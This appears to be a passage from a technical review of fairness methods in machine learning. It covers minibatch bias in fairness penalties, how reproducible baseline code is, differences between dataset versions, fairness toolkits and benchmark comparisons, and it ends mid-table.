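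Whether bias can explain this result depends on the batch size, which the paper doesn't give for this experiment. If each step used all 3,000 people with known gender, plug-in ERMI would be too high by at most about 0.0003. With a minibatch of 64, only about six people would have a known gender, and plug-in ERMI could be too high by around 0.2. In real data, gender may also not be missing at random. If people with low predicted incomes withheld their gender more often, FERMI's estimate would be biased too.

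Another plot compares training with FERMI and with the method of Mary and colleagues, using minibatches of 128 and the setup from the latter's own paper. FERMI converged, but the other method failed to reach a stationary point. Lowy and colleagues conclude that this other method, which also lacks a convergence proof, does not converge.

The bias in a plug-in penalty in effect changes the objective, but with suitable step sizes training can still settle at a stationary point of the changed objective. If bias were the only problem, the training loss would level off at a worse value than FERMI's. A loss that keeps fluctuating is more likely due to noise, a step size that is too large or an unstable kernel estimate, and one setting isn't enough to rule these out.

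### How large a minibatch is large enough

Buyl and colleagues measured how batch size affects a fairness penalty. They trained a model without the penalty on ACSIncome census data, then split the 39,133 test records into batches. For each batch they computed SmoothMax, their penalty that approximates the largest violation over groups. Small batches overestimated the penalty, and the smallest gave mostly meaningless values because some groups were missing. With batches of about 1,024 records or more, the average was close to the value for the whole test set. They used batches of 4,096 in all their experiments to be safe.

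This suggests that bias is a minor problem with minibatches of a few thousand examples, although Buyl and colleagues tested only one fixed, unfair model and did not train models at different batch sizes. The same excess matters more for a nearly fair model, because its true penalty is close to zero.

One can work out how much a model could gain by exploiting the excess. For two groups and two outcomes, plug-in ERMI is too high by up to 1/(n − 1) when predictions are independent of the group, and the excess disappears if the model gives everyone the same probability. Multiplying by the fairness weight λ gives the most that a model can save by making its predictions less informative:

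| Minibatch size | Largest saving at λ = 10 | Largest saving at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 0.24 |

On Adult, predicting a 25% chance of a high income for everyone gives a log loss of 0.56, so accurate predictions can lower the loss by at most that much. At λ = 10, where Lowy and colleagues recommend starting, minibatches of 1,024 are easily large enough to keep the bias from outweighing this gain. At λ = 1,000, the same minibatches could give uninformative predictions a lower training objective than accurate ones. A biased method may therefore match an unbiased one over most of the trade-off curve and fall behind only at the strictest fairness settings.

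Keeping information from earlier minibatches may limit the harm from gradient bias, as using larger minibatches can. *FairGrad* (2022) iteratively learns a weight for each group based on whether the group is advantaged. If such weights carry over from one minibatch to the next, errors in individual minibatches can partly cancel. FERMI's matrix W has the same advantage, so keeping this information may matter as much as having an unbiased gradient.

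### Small batches after training

Batch size can affect fairness even after training. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a "fairness layer" to the end of a network. The layer replaces the predictions for a batch with the closest set that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' average predictions. It runs during training and when the model makes predictions for new people.

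Enforcing the constraint separately on each small batch can be far too strict. Suppose a perfectly fair model makes predictions with a standard deviation of 1, and each batch contains ten people from each of two groups. The gap between the group means in a batch averages about 0.36 by chance alone. A limit of 0.05, which Troxell and colleagues used in one experiment, would force the layer to change most of these predictions even though the model is already fair.

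Satisfying the constraint in every batch also doesn't guarantee fairness overall. If nine men and one woman in one batch all score 0.8, and one man and nine women in another all score 0.2, neither batch has a gap between men and women, but over both batches men average 0.74 and women 0.26. Troxell and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if every batch has the same proportion of each group.

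For small batches, they propose an algorithm that lets individual batches exceed the limit but raises a penalty as violations accumulate. Their theorem guarantees that the average of the batch gaps eventually falls to the limit. They state that this average equals the overall gap when group proportions are stable, but because it averages absolute values, the two are equal only if all the batch gaps have the same sign. In the example with ten people per group, the average is 0.36 although the overall gap is zero. The upward bias that distorts minibatch penalties therefore also makes this guarantee stricter than necessary.

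The experiments give some indirect evidence about training. Troxell and colleagues compared the fairness layer with two penalty methods and with a projection method, which trains without any fairness term and adjusts the predictions afterwards. On 32 synthetic datasets, the layer's median improvement in test loss over each of these methods was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with training batches of 256 (20 according to an appendix). The gap widened even for the projection method, which has no fairness gradient that could be biased, so the wider gap for the penalty methods may not be due to biased gradients.

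With batches of 2,000, the penalty method whose weight was tuned on validation data often exceeded the fairness limit, in four cases by more than 15 times. Minibatch bias can't easily explain this, because it makes the measured violation too large and so pushes a model towards smaller gaps.

On CelebA smile detection, the two penalty methods reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with 81% to 92% for the fairness layer. Both used very large penalty weights. At such weights, the excess in a minibatch penalty would push the model towards uninformative predictions, but unstable training could have the same effect.

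### A test that isolates the bias

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated bias from these other causes. Doing so would require training the same model with the same penalty and changing only how each minibatch estimates it. The squared gap in average predicted probabilities, (r₁ − r₂)², is a convenient penalty because it has simple estimates with and without bias:

| Version | How it estimates the penalty or its gradient | What it contributes to the test |
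|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Squares the gap in the minibatch | Includes the bias |
| Corrected | Subtracts each group's variance in the minibatch, divided by n − 1 | Removes the bias but keeps no memory |
| Running estimate | Multiplies an average gap from earlier minibatches by the current gradient of the gap | Adds memory |
| Full-data gap | Computes the gap on the whole dataset and its gradient on the minibatch | Removes the bias and most of the noise |

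The running estimate applies FERMI's approach to this penalty. The squared gap equals the maximum over w of 2w(r₁ − r₂) − w², and gradient ascent on w makes w follow the average gap over recent minibatches. With group shares computed in advance, the running estimate works even at a batch size of one. The plug-in version needs at least one person from each group and the corrected version at least two, so the test should include a rule for minibatches with too few.

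The batch size should range from one to the full dataset. Every version should train on the same minibatches in the same order, because data order causes much of the variation in fairness between runs. All versions should also make the same number of passes through the data and be tuned over the same number of settings. The learning rate needs separate tuning at each batch size, since a rate that suits the full dataset may be too high for a minibatch of eight. Repeating the comparison with an equal number of updates would show whether small minibatches leave too little time to train.

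The experiment should record the exact loss and penalty on the whole training set, as well as test error and violation. The training values show whether a version failed to minimise its objective or minimised it but performs poorly on new people.

If bias determines the ranking, the plug-in version should fall behind the corrected one as minibatches shrink, especially at high fairness weights and when one group is rare. Its predictions within each group should also become more alike. If the plug-in and corrected versions perform equally well but the running estimate beats both, using information from earlier minibatches matters more than bias. On the full dataset, the plug-in and corrected versions should be almost identical. If FERMI's released code still beats the plug-in version there when both use the same penalty, the cause must be its solver, its tuning or another implementation detail.

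## Whether the baseline code runs and is used fairly

In practice, comparing training methods means comparing their code. A new method may beat an old one because the old method is worse, or because someone adapted the old method's code badly or ran it with poor settings. The FERMI paper's table of methods is useful here because it has separate columns for what a method allows in theory and what its released code can do.

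### The FERMI paper's table of methods

Lowy and colleagues judge FERMI and ten other in-processing methods on six properties. The ten include adversarial debiasing (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), Donini and colleagues' method for support vector machines, Jiang and colleagues' method based on Wasserstein distance, and a method by Rezaei and colleagues. The brackets in the last two columns show whether the minibatch gradients are unbiased and whether the convergence proof covers minibatches.

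| Method | Non-binary targets | Non-binary attributes | Code for non-binary data | Beyond logistic regression | Minibatch training (unbiased) | Convergence proof (minibatches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERMI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (yes) | Yes (yes) |
| Cho, Hwang and Suh, kernel density | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (no) | No |
| Cho, Hwang and Suh, mutual information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (yes) | No |
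| Baharlouei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (no) |
| Rezaei and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mary and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (no) | No |
| MinDiff | No | No | No | Yes | Yes (no) | No |
| Donini and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (no) | No |
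| Reductions (Agarwal and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes (no) |

Six of the eleven methods, as described, accept both non-binary targets and non-binary attributes, but only four have code that handles both. Adversarial debiasing is one of the two that don't. Its adversary could predict five racial groups instead of two, but anyone who wants to test that version has to write it. The missing code is probably why Lowy and colleagues plot only three of the five competing methods they name as able to handle the Communities and Crime task.

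The table also doesn't match the list of FERMI's baselines. The baselines that Lowy and colleagues name for their full-batch experiment on Adult include two older in-processing methods that the table leaves out, but not adversarial debiasing or the reductions method. The absence of the reductions method is surprising, since it has a convergence proof and an implementation in the Fairlearn toolkit.

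### Where the table conflicts with the experiments

The public implementations of Baharlouei and colleagues' method and of Cho, Hwang and Suh's kernel method were both binary, so Lowy and colleagues had to extend them for the Communities and Crime experiment. The table nevertheless lists both methods as having non-binary code. Its ticks may refer to the versions that Lowy and colleagues extended themselves.

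Reading a tick as meaning that the code handles either non-binary targets or non-binary attributes doesn't fit the rest of the column, because the reductions method has a cross even though Defrance and colleagues list Fairlearn's version as accepting any number of groups. Without the two doubtful ticks, only FERMI and the method of Mary and colleagues have non-binary code from their own authors.

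In the experiment, the method of Mary and colleagues came second to FERMI, and the two methods that Lowy and colleagues had extended did worse. Those two may be worse at the task, or the extension may have weakened them. Running the extended code on a dataset with two groups and two labels would help to tell which, because it should give the same results there as the original binary code with the same settings and random seed. A mismatch would suggest a bug, but a match would not prove that the non-binary part is correct.

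The table also lists Baharlouei and colleagues' method as having no stochastic algorithm, yet Lowy and colleagues ran it on Adult with minibatches of 1 to 64. If the table is right, someone had to write a minibatch version, most likely Lowy and colleagues. In that case, the failure to beat the majority-label baseline at a batch size of one reflects the adaptation, not the method as Baharlouei and colleagues released it. In the comparison's favour, three people (Baharlouei, Beirami and Razaviyayn) co-wrote both papers, so whoever adapted the method could draw on first-hand knowledge of it.

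The table marks the mutual-information method of Cho, Hwang and Suh as "unbiased", but the paper's introduction contradicts this. Whether the mark is correct may also depend on the code. The gradients are unbiased in the same sense as FERMI's if the code rewrites the penalty as a sum over people, as in *f-FERM*, but not if it puts minibatch frequencies into the usual formula.

### How much code exists and still works

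"Code available" can mean any of four things:

- Public code for the method exists.
- The code runs with current software.
- The code reproduces the numbers in the original paper.
- The code covers the setting of the new comparison, such as three classes or very small minibatches.

The FERMI table is mainly about the last of these. The largest count of whether code exists is in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* by Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), who examined 142 papers on fair classification with tabular data. They treated each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments, and found source code for the analyses in 108 of them (39%), searching online if a paper gave no link. They didn't count code that implements a new method but leaves out the paper's experiments, so the share of methods with some public code is probably higher. The papers appeared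 in 2021 or earlier, but a check of 2023 papers found that data practices had largely stayed the same.

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report public code for 56% of the methods they reviewed (9 of 16 works). They cover only work that combines group fairness with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions, and they include pre-processing and post-processing. One of the nine code links leads only to a codebase that the method builds on, and one of the works without a link is a philosophical paper. Without that link and that paper, the figure is 8 of 15, or 53%.

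A link doesn't show who wrote the code, either. For Learning Fair Representations, a 2013 method, the linked account's name matches none of the five authors, so the code may be someone else's reimplementation.

Both studies recorded whether code was available, but not whether it runs. Some of it may no longer run, because some of the linked methods are more than ten years old and the libraries they depend on may have changed. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) add in *FFB* that fairness methods are written in different programming languages and frameworks, which makes them hard to reproduce or run side by side.

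When Kliachkin and colleagues compared methods for training under fairness constraints, they implemented three of the recent algorithms themselves because nobody had done so before.

### Why published accuracies differ

Han and colleagues also collected the accuracies that five papers from 2013 to 2018 reported for two standard datasets. The highest and lowest figures differ by 0.17 on Adult and by 0.09 on German Credit. The lowest figure on Adult is about 0.68, below the 0.75 achieved by always predicting the majority label.

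Han and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in how the papers prepared and split the data, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The five papers propose different methods and may have aimed for different levels of fairness, and either difference could change accuracy by several points. The 0.17 spread is therefore not an estimate of the effect of preprocessing, but it is still a good reason not to copy a baseline's accuracy from its original paper into a new table.

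Running the baseline twice is safer. The first run, with the original data and settings, tests whether the code still reproduces the published result. The second, with the data, model and splits of the new comparison, gives the number to report. Without the first run, a poor result in the second could come from a broken installation.

Lowy and colleagues came close to doing this when they tested whether Mary and colleagues' method converges in its original setup. But they don't say whether their run matched the originally published accuracy and fairness. If it did, the failure to converge would be much harder to blame on the implementation.

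### The same dataset in different versions

Two papers that both use the Adult dataset may not use the same records. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) uses a version with 48,842 records, in which 23.9% of people have a high income. Han and colleagues use a version with 45,222 records, in which 24.8% do. Always predicting a low income misclassifies everyone with a high income, so its error differs by almost one percentage point between the two versions because of the data alone.

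The two versions of COMPAS differ more. Oldfield and colleagues use 5,278 defendants and label 53% of them positive, while Han and colleagues use 6,172 and label 45% positive. The percentages probably differ because one version counts reoffending as the positive outcome and the other counts not reoffending. If so, a method that optimises equal opportunity for the positive label would protect different people in the two versions.

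Simson and colleagues found eight ways of treating race in COMPAS, which records six racial categories. Of 69 papers that used the dataset, 59 gave enough information to tell how they treated race. Only one kept all six categories, while 38 discarded the people in some categories and 20 merged categories. In 53 of the papers, only two groups remained.

Many papers don't describe their data well enough for anyone to repeat the preparation. In half of the 262 experiments that predicted a target, Simson and colleagues could not determine which features the model used, or had to guess. They could not determine the target in 16% of the experiments, or the sensitive attribute in 9%.

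Simson and colleagues tested whether data preparation choices affect rankings on the Bank Marketing dataset, where the task is to predict whether a customer will open a term deposit after a sales call. Nine papers had prepared the data in seven different ways. The papers used two versions of the file, chose age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute, and used three rules to divide people into two age groups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven prepared datasets, averaged the results over ten train-test splits, and ranked the models.

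Rankings by F1 score were similar across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, but rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of only 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model in one version was the second least fair in another. Simson and colleagues repeated the test with methods designed for fairness, and the rankings were again unstable.

The correlation of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of careless preprocessing. Some versions compare age groups and others compare jobs or marital status, and there is no reason to expect the fairest model by age to also be the fairest by marital status. Noise also lowers the correlation, since if the models differ little in fairness, their ranking would change even between new splits of the same version. Comparing only the versions that use age, and measuring how well repeated runs of one version agree, would separate these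 causes. Whatever the cause, a claim that one method is fairer than another "on Bank" means little unless the paper says which version it used.

Documentation doesn't help if the data lack the information needed for the comparison. Ten of the 22 papers that used German Credit reported taking people's sex or gender from it. Simson and colleagues say this is a widespread mistake, because the column used doesn't contain that information. Lowy and colleagues and Han and colleagues both list gender as a sensitive attribute for German Credit, so their results by gender on this dataset are doubtful.

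Even uniform preprocessing can favour some methods. FFB converts each categorical feature into yes-or-no columns, one for each value. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the large number of columns hurts LAFTR, an adversarial method that learns a new representation of the data. They point out that LAFTR did well on COMPAS, which they describe as having the smallest input of the datasets. However, Han and colleagues list 405 columns for COMPAS after preprocessing, compared with 101 for Adult and 58 for German Credit. Either one of these descriptions is wrong or the code changed between the two papers.

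Han and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about the sensitive attributes. Its dataset summary lists age for COMPAS and gender and race for Bank, while its results use gender and race for COMPAS and age for Bank. The summary probably has the two entries swapped. Readers can check such mistakes only if the data-loading code is public, as it is for FFB.

### What the toolkits offer

Toolkits save researchers from collecting separate implementations. Six packages are relevant to comparisons of in-processing methods, and they differ in the settings they cover:

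| Package | What it implements | Documented settings | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | A broad collection of metrics and mitigation methods | Binary attributes for the one method that ABCFair takes from it | Basis of a 2025 framework by Oldfield and colleagues |
| Fairlearn | Metrics and several methods, including reductions | Reductions with any number of groups, for hard predictions | Part of ABCFair in 2024 |
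| fairret | Penalties to add to a training loss | One or several attributes with any number of groups, for soft predictions | Baseline for Kliachkin and colleagues in 2025 |
| FFB | Seven in-processing methods | Binary targets and binary attributes | Experiments by Ganesh and colleagues in 2024 |
| ABCFair | Ten methods for all three stages, from six other packages | Binary targets, several attribute formats, hard and soft predictions | Its own benchmark in 2024 |
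| Constrained-training package | Four algorithms for training under constraints | Binary targets, with tests on two and five groups | Its own benchmark in 2025 |

The last column shows only that someone got the package to run, possibly in an old release, not whether anyone still maintains it in 2026. To find out, a researcher has to check the repository for the date of the last release, unanswered bug reports and the supported versions of Python and PyTorch. The researcher should then state in the paper which release they used.

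The most obvious gap is support for non-binary targets. FFB, ABCFair and the constrained-training package all assume two classes, and so does FairPrep, the framework for pre-processing methods that Oldfield and colleagues built on AIF360. None of the four provides a ready-made baseline for repeating FERMI's three-class experiment.

Documentation may understate which attributes the code can handle. Han and colleagues limit FFB to binary attributes, but Defrance and colleagues list the two methods they took from FFB, LAFTR and Prejudice Remover, as accepting any number of categories. Either FFB's code is more general than Han and colleagues describe, or Defrance and colleagues adapted it. The FERMI table shows the opposite problem for adversarial debiasing, where the method is more general than its code.

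A package can also accept more groups than the data cover. The constrained-training package can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups from US census data, but the survey behind these data goes to only about 3.5 million households a year.

The packages also differ in how easy it is to change the training procedure. AIF360 and Fairlearn follow the design of scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, where a single command trains the whole model. Han and colleagues complain that this design, together with complicated dependencies within the code, makes the methods hard to understand and modify. They were promoting their own package, but their criticism matters for studies of minibatch bias, which require control over every update. FFB provides PyTorch training scripts in which the batch size and the penalty are easy to change. The single command is more convenient for someone who just wants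 to apply an established method.

A toolkit's version of a method may differ from the original. FFB trains its adversarial methods with gradient reversal, a technique from another paper, because it makes training more stable. The AIF360 implementation that can allow twice the requested violation is more harmful, because a user who requests the same limit for every method would be comparing them at different actual limits.

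### Who adapted and tuned the baseline

Modifying a baseline is often unavoidable and can help the baseline. Kliachkin and colleagues changed one of their algorithms, the switching subgradient method, to allow different step sizes for the loss and the constraints, where the original uses one for both. They also applied SSL-ALM beyond the linear constraints it was designed for. They state both changes, so readers know that the results may not carry over to the algorithms as first published.

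Papers should also report how they tuned each method. Lowy and colleagues give the ranges they searched for FERMI's fairness weight, learning rate and number of iterations, but not for the baselines. In the experiment on coloured digits, they report choosing the best fairness weight for every method on a validation set. For the Adult curves, the paper doesn't state whether they tried as many settings for the baselines as for FERMI. Tuning strongly affected rankings in the experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, so some of FERMI's lead could come from more tuning.

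Kliachkin and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings on validation data, but their experiment with two racial groups still put one baseline at a disadvantage. The constrained algorithms limited the difference in average loss between the groups, while the penalised baseline from the fairret package was trained to equalise accuracy. The plots showed the difference in loss, which only the constrained algorithms had targeted directly. A second experiment, with five groups by marital status, was a fairer test because the penalty used the same loss differences as the constraints.

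In that experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues chose settings by their results after 60 seconds of training, which favours algorithms that make fast progress early. They report that the penalised baseline was sensitive to its penalty weight and needed considerable computation beforehand to find a good one, while the constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings. A comparison that times only the final run would leave out the computation spent on tuning, and so hide this advantage of the constrained algorithms.

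A paper can cover all of this in a few lines per baseline. For instance, it might say that the code is the original authors' latest release, extended from two classes to three for the new paper, that the extended version matches the original on binary data, and that every method had 40 tuning runs over ranges listed in an appendix.

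## What standardised benchmarks have found

A benchmark runs many methods on the same data with the same training procedure, which removes much of the variation between papers. Its builders still have to choose the metric, the groups and the settings, and five benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 differ in these choices. None of them includes FERMI, so they neither confirm nor refute its lead over other methods, but they do show which kinds of result hold when the setting changes.

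### Which datasets have a stable gap

A dataset can test a fairness method only if a model trained without it treats the groups differently. Han and colleagues checked this for the 14 datasets in FFB, ten tabular and four of face photographs. They trained a plain network ten times per dataset with different splits and seeds. The table gives the demographic parity gaps on the tabular datasets, in percentage points with standard deviations. ACS stands for the American Community Survey, a US census survey.

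| Dataset | Gap by gender | Gap by race or age | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 12.2 ± 0.7 (race) | Yes |
| COMPAS | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 16.8 ± 3.5 (race) | Yes |
| ACS income | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 (race) | Yes |
| ACS travel time | 8.6 ± 0.5 | 9.6 ± 0.7 (race) | Yes |
| German Credit | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 12.2 ± 6.0 (age) | No |
| Bank Marketing | Not tested | 10.9 ± 4.3 (age) | No |
| KDD Census | 3.6 ± 1.6 | 1.4 ± 1.2 (race) | No |
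| ACS public coverage | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.3 (race) | No |
| ACS employment | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.4 (race) | No |
| ACS mobility | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 (race) | No |

All four image datasets passed, with gaps of up to 52 points. German Credit and Bank Marketing failed because their gaps vary too much between runs. The other four datasets failed because their gaps are small.

A network can show a small demographic parity gap on biased data if it gives almost everyone the same label. This evidently happened on ACS mobility, where 76.5% of people have the more common label and the network's accuracy was 76.8%. KDD Census is similar, with 93.7% of people in the larger class and an accuracy of about 95%. The network's scores on KDD Census still differed by gender, with an area of 5.2 ± 0.4 points between the two groups' distributions, so the dataset may suit a comparison on soft predictions.

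A stable gap alone doesn't make a dataset suitable for benchmarking. *BiMi Sheets* cites work by Fabris and colleagues that considers Adult, COMPAS and German Credit all inappropriate for benchmarking mitigation methods, although FFB recommends the first two. These positions can both be right, because the FFB test shows only that a method has a gap to reduce, not that the task resembles a real decision or that the records are sound.

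A dataset's suitability also depends on how the groups are defined. FFB advises against using ACS public coverage, but Defrance and colleagues use a larger version of this health-insurance task as the main example in ABCFair. With two groups, their model trained without a fairness method already met the loosest violation limit they set for soft predictions. Across combinations of sex, age and race, its violation was 0.48, so the methods had plenty to correct.

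*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) provides 44 tabular datasets with 118 to more than 3.2 million records each. It specifies a default target, sensitive attribute and preprocessing for every dataset and lists different versions of a dataset separately. If two papers keep those defaults, a difference in their results can't come from different data preparation.

### HSIC's lead in FFB

In FFB, Han and colleagues tested which in-processing methods offer the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They compared plain training against penalties on group differences, Prejudice Remover (a mutual-information penalty), a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), adversarial debiasing and LAFTR. Their 45,079 training runs took 14,428 GPU hours.

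HSIC had the best trade-off overall. It lowered violations on tabular data with little loss of accuracy, but it did worse on images.

This ranking is less certain because of how the datasets were pooled. Each method's scores were divided by those of plain training, so a dataset with almost no gap can have a large influence. On ACS mobility, a rise in the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 points doubles the normalised violation, while a 0.1-point rise on Adult changes it by less than 1%. If the pooled plots include the datasets that FFB advises against, noise on those datasets could affect the order of the methods.

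Training length may explain part of the weaker result on images. Every run lasted 150 training steps. If a step is one update, a network with minibatches of 128 trained on 19,200 photographs, less than a tenth of CelebA, while a network on Adult went through the data at least three times. A method that learns slowly would then look worse on images. The training description also gives two initial learning rates, 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

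Ganesh and colleagues found that HSIC's lead on tabular data disappeared under other training settings. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a further comparison on COMPAS, with one hand-tuned fairness weight per method for all its datasets:

| Method | Gender: accuracy | Gender: parity gap | Race: accuracy | Race: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65% | 16 | 65% | 14 |
| Parity-gap penalty | 63% | 12 | 65% | 9.1 |
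| HSIC | 64% | 15 | 64% | 8.2 |
| Prejudice Remover | 63% | 12 | 64% | 8.9 |
| LAFTR | 65% | 17 | 65% | 13 |

HSIC has the smallest gap by race, but its gap by gender is barely smaller than that of plain training. The differences between the methods are mostly small compared with the standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5 points that FFB found for plain training on COMPAS. Unless the figures are averages over many runs, they don't establish how the methods rank.

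FFB's other main finding is that, for most methods, a larger fairness weight gave a smaller violation. Adversarial debiasing was the exception. Its results were scattered with no trade-off pattern, so a user can't predict the effect of raising the weight. This isn't true of adversarial training in general, since LAFTR, also an adversarial method, had the steadiest fairness of all the methods during training.

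Changing the fairness weights also failed to give control on Jigsaw, a set of online comments that FFB tested in addition to the 14 datasets. It affected the ratio between the groups' rates but not the difference, which can happen if a method changes how many comments it labels toxic overall.

### How the setting changes the ranking

Defrance and colleagues argue that searching for the best method on each dataset is of limited use, because users have different needs. Their ABCFair benchmark therefore scores ten methods on seven fairness criteria, in three attribute formats and for both hard and soft outputs. The criteria are demographic parity, equal opportunity, and comparisons between groups of false positive rates, precision, false omission rates, accuracy and F1 scores.

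For each setting, they set three limits on the violation and report the best performance that a method reached within each limit, averaged over five seeds. On ACS public coverage, with demographic parity for soft outputs, the order of the methods changed with both the format and the limit:

- Label Flipping, a pre-processing method that changes some training labels, matched the untreated model's AUROC of 81.2% at all three limits with two groups. With several attributes in parallel, it met none of the limits.
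- LAFTR was level with the best methods at a limit of 0.05 with two groups, with an AUROC of 81.3%. At a limit of 0.01, its AUROC fell to 65.4%, with a standard error of 3.6 points.

A method with a missing entry in the tables might still meet the limit at a fairness strength that Defrance and colleagues didn't try. They first tried five strengths per method, then added others by hand to fill gaps.

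They also chose the network, learning rate and batch size for each dataset by the validation performance of the model trained without a fairness method, and used them for every method. This makes the comparison uniform but favours methods that work well with those settings.

For hard decisions, the paper lists the untreated model's violation as 0.31 for intersectional groups and 0.50 for attributes in parallel. By the paper's reasoning, the intersectional violation can't be smaller than the parallel one, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

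### Biased labels and actual outcomes

ABCFair includes a dataset, SchoolPerformance, that helps test whether fairness actually reduces accuracy. It has two labels for each of 856 students. One is a person's guess, based on some of the student's characteristics, about whether the student would succeed, and the other is the real outcome. Defrance and colleagues trained every method on the guesses and evaluated it on both labels, with sex and parents' education as sensitive attributes.

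Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when judged against the outcomes. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses also did worse on the outcomes. This makes sense if models learn some of the guessers' prejudice, because a method that preserves accuracy on the guesses then preserves that prejudice too.

The result comes from one small dataset. If a fifth of the students were in the test set, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Real outcomes may also contain bias, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. Human guesses are an unusual source of labels, so the finding may not carry over to records of repayment or income. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a small loss of accuracy on biased labels as proof that a method is better.

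### Constraints against penalties on census income

Kliachkin and colleagues asked how well recent algorithms for constrained training work in practice. Their first test predicts whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, with race recorded as white or non-white. It has 17,917 people, of whom 1,792 are in the test set. The table gives test results over ten runs, with standard deviations:

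| Method | Independence violation | Equalized odds violation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.019 |
| fairret penalty | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.019 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| ALM (SSL-ALM without smoothing) | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.244 ± 0.007 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.239 ± 0.020 |
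| Switching subgradient | 0.103 ± 0.018 | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 |

With two groups, the independence (demographic parity) violation in the table is half the difference between their rates.

SSL-ALM improves on plain training's independence score by 0.015, which is larger than the spread between runs and about six times the standard error of the difference. SSL-ALM's error is 0.014 higher than plain training's, but this difference is less certain, at about two standard errors. The runs show no clear difference between the fairret penalty and plain training on either score. They also show no clear difference between SSL-ALM and fairret, whose scores differ by only about one and a half standard errors on both measures.

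Randomly replacing some of the plain model's predictions with the majority label is a harder test. High earners make up 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people, so always predicting the majority label, low income, has an error between those figures. Random replacement would reach SSL-ALM's independence violation at an error of at most 0.224, or about 0.220 if three quarters of the people are white. SSL-ALM's error is 0.223, so it may do no better than random replacement on this criterion, and Stochastic Ghost does worse.

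SSL-ALM looks better on equalized odds, where random replacement would need an error of about 0.231 to match it. Its constraint concerns average loss, so weak results on independence don't mean that it failed to meet that constraint.

The benchmark also shows only one point per method, and the choice of point matters. Kliachkin and colleagues set the fairret penalty weight to 3 in order to satisfy the constraint. Their validation runs suggest that a smaller weight would have given a different picture:

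| Setting | Validation loss | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| fairret, weight 1 | 0.406 ± 0.004 | 0.010 ± 0.007 |
| fairret, weight 3 | 0.539 ± 0.026 | 0.004 ± 0.005 |
| SSL-ALM, chosen setting | 0.447 ± 0.012 | 0.007 ± 0.009 |

With a weight of 1, the penalty has a clearly lower loss than SSL-ALM, and their violations differ by less than the spread.

Stochastic Ghost's results are hard to interpret because the paper gives two values for one of its settings, 0.8 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. On validation data, 0.8 gave a loss of 0.612 and 0.1 gave a loss of 0.475. The appendix also gives 0.4 for the parameter that randomises the minibatch size, and states that this makes the average size match that of the other methods. But by the paper's formula, each doubled size would be 0.6 times as likely as the size before it, so the average would be infinite.

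The second test uses data from Virginia, with people divided into five groups by marital status. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the mean across the groups. Plain training exceeded this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. The penalised model stayed within the limit for every group on the training data, but eventually exceeded it for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained algorithms stayed within the limit for every group.

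In the validation runs, the penalty did slightly better than the constrained algorithms. At a penalty weight of 0.4, the loss was 0.512 ± 0.002 and the violation was only 0.001. The switching subgradient method reached a loss of 0.519 ± 0.004, and SSL-ALM reached 0.530 ± 0.006 at its best setting. These differences exceed the spread over five runs. But at a penalty weight of 0.3, the violation rose to 0.030, so the penalty's advantage depended on finding the right weight.

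### Training on private synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested fairness methods for settings where developers never see the real records. They used synthetic data made with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the result. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. The main generator they used, AIM, takes small tables of counts from the real data, adds noise, fits a distribution to the noisy tables and draws synthetic records from it.

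The experiments used Adult, COMPAS, census income data from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They combined eight fairness methods with three kinds of classifier, 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, and 20 seeds. The test data were always real. All attributes and targets were binary.

Compared with training on private data alone, adding a fairness method changed the absolute gaps between groups as follows:

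| Gap | Average change | Share of comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −0.119 | 72.6% |
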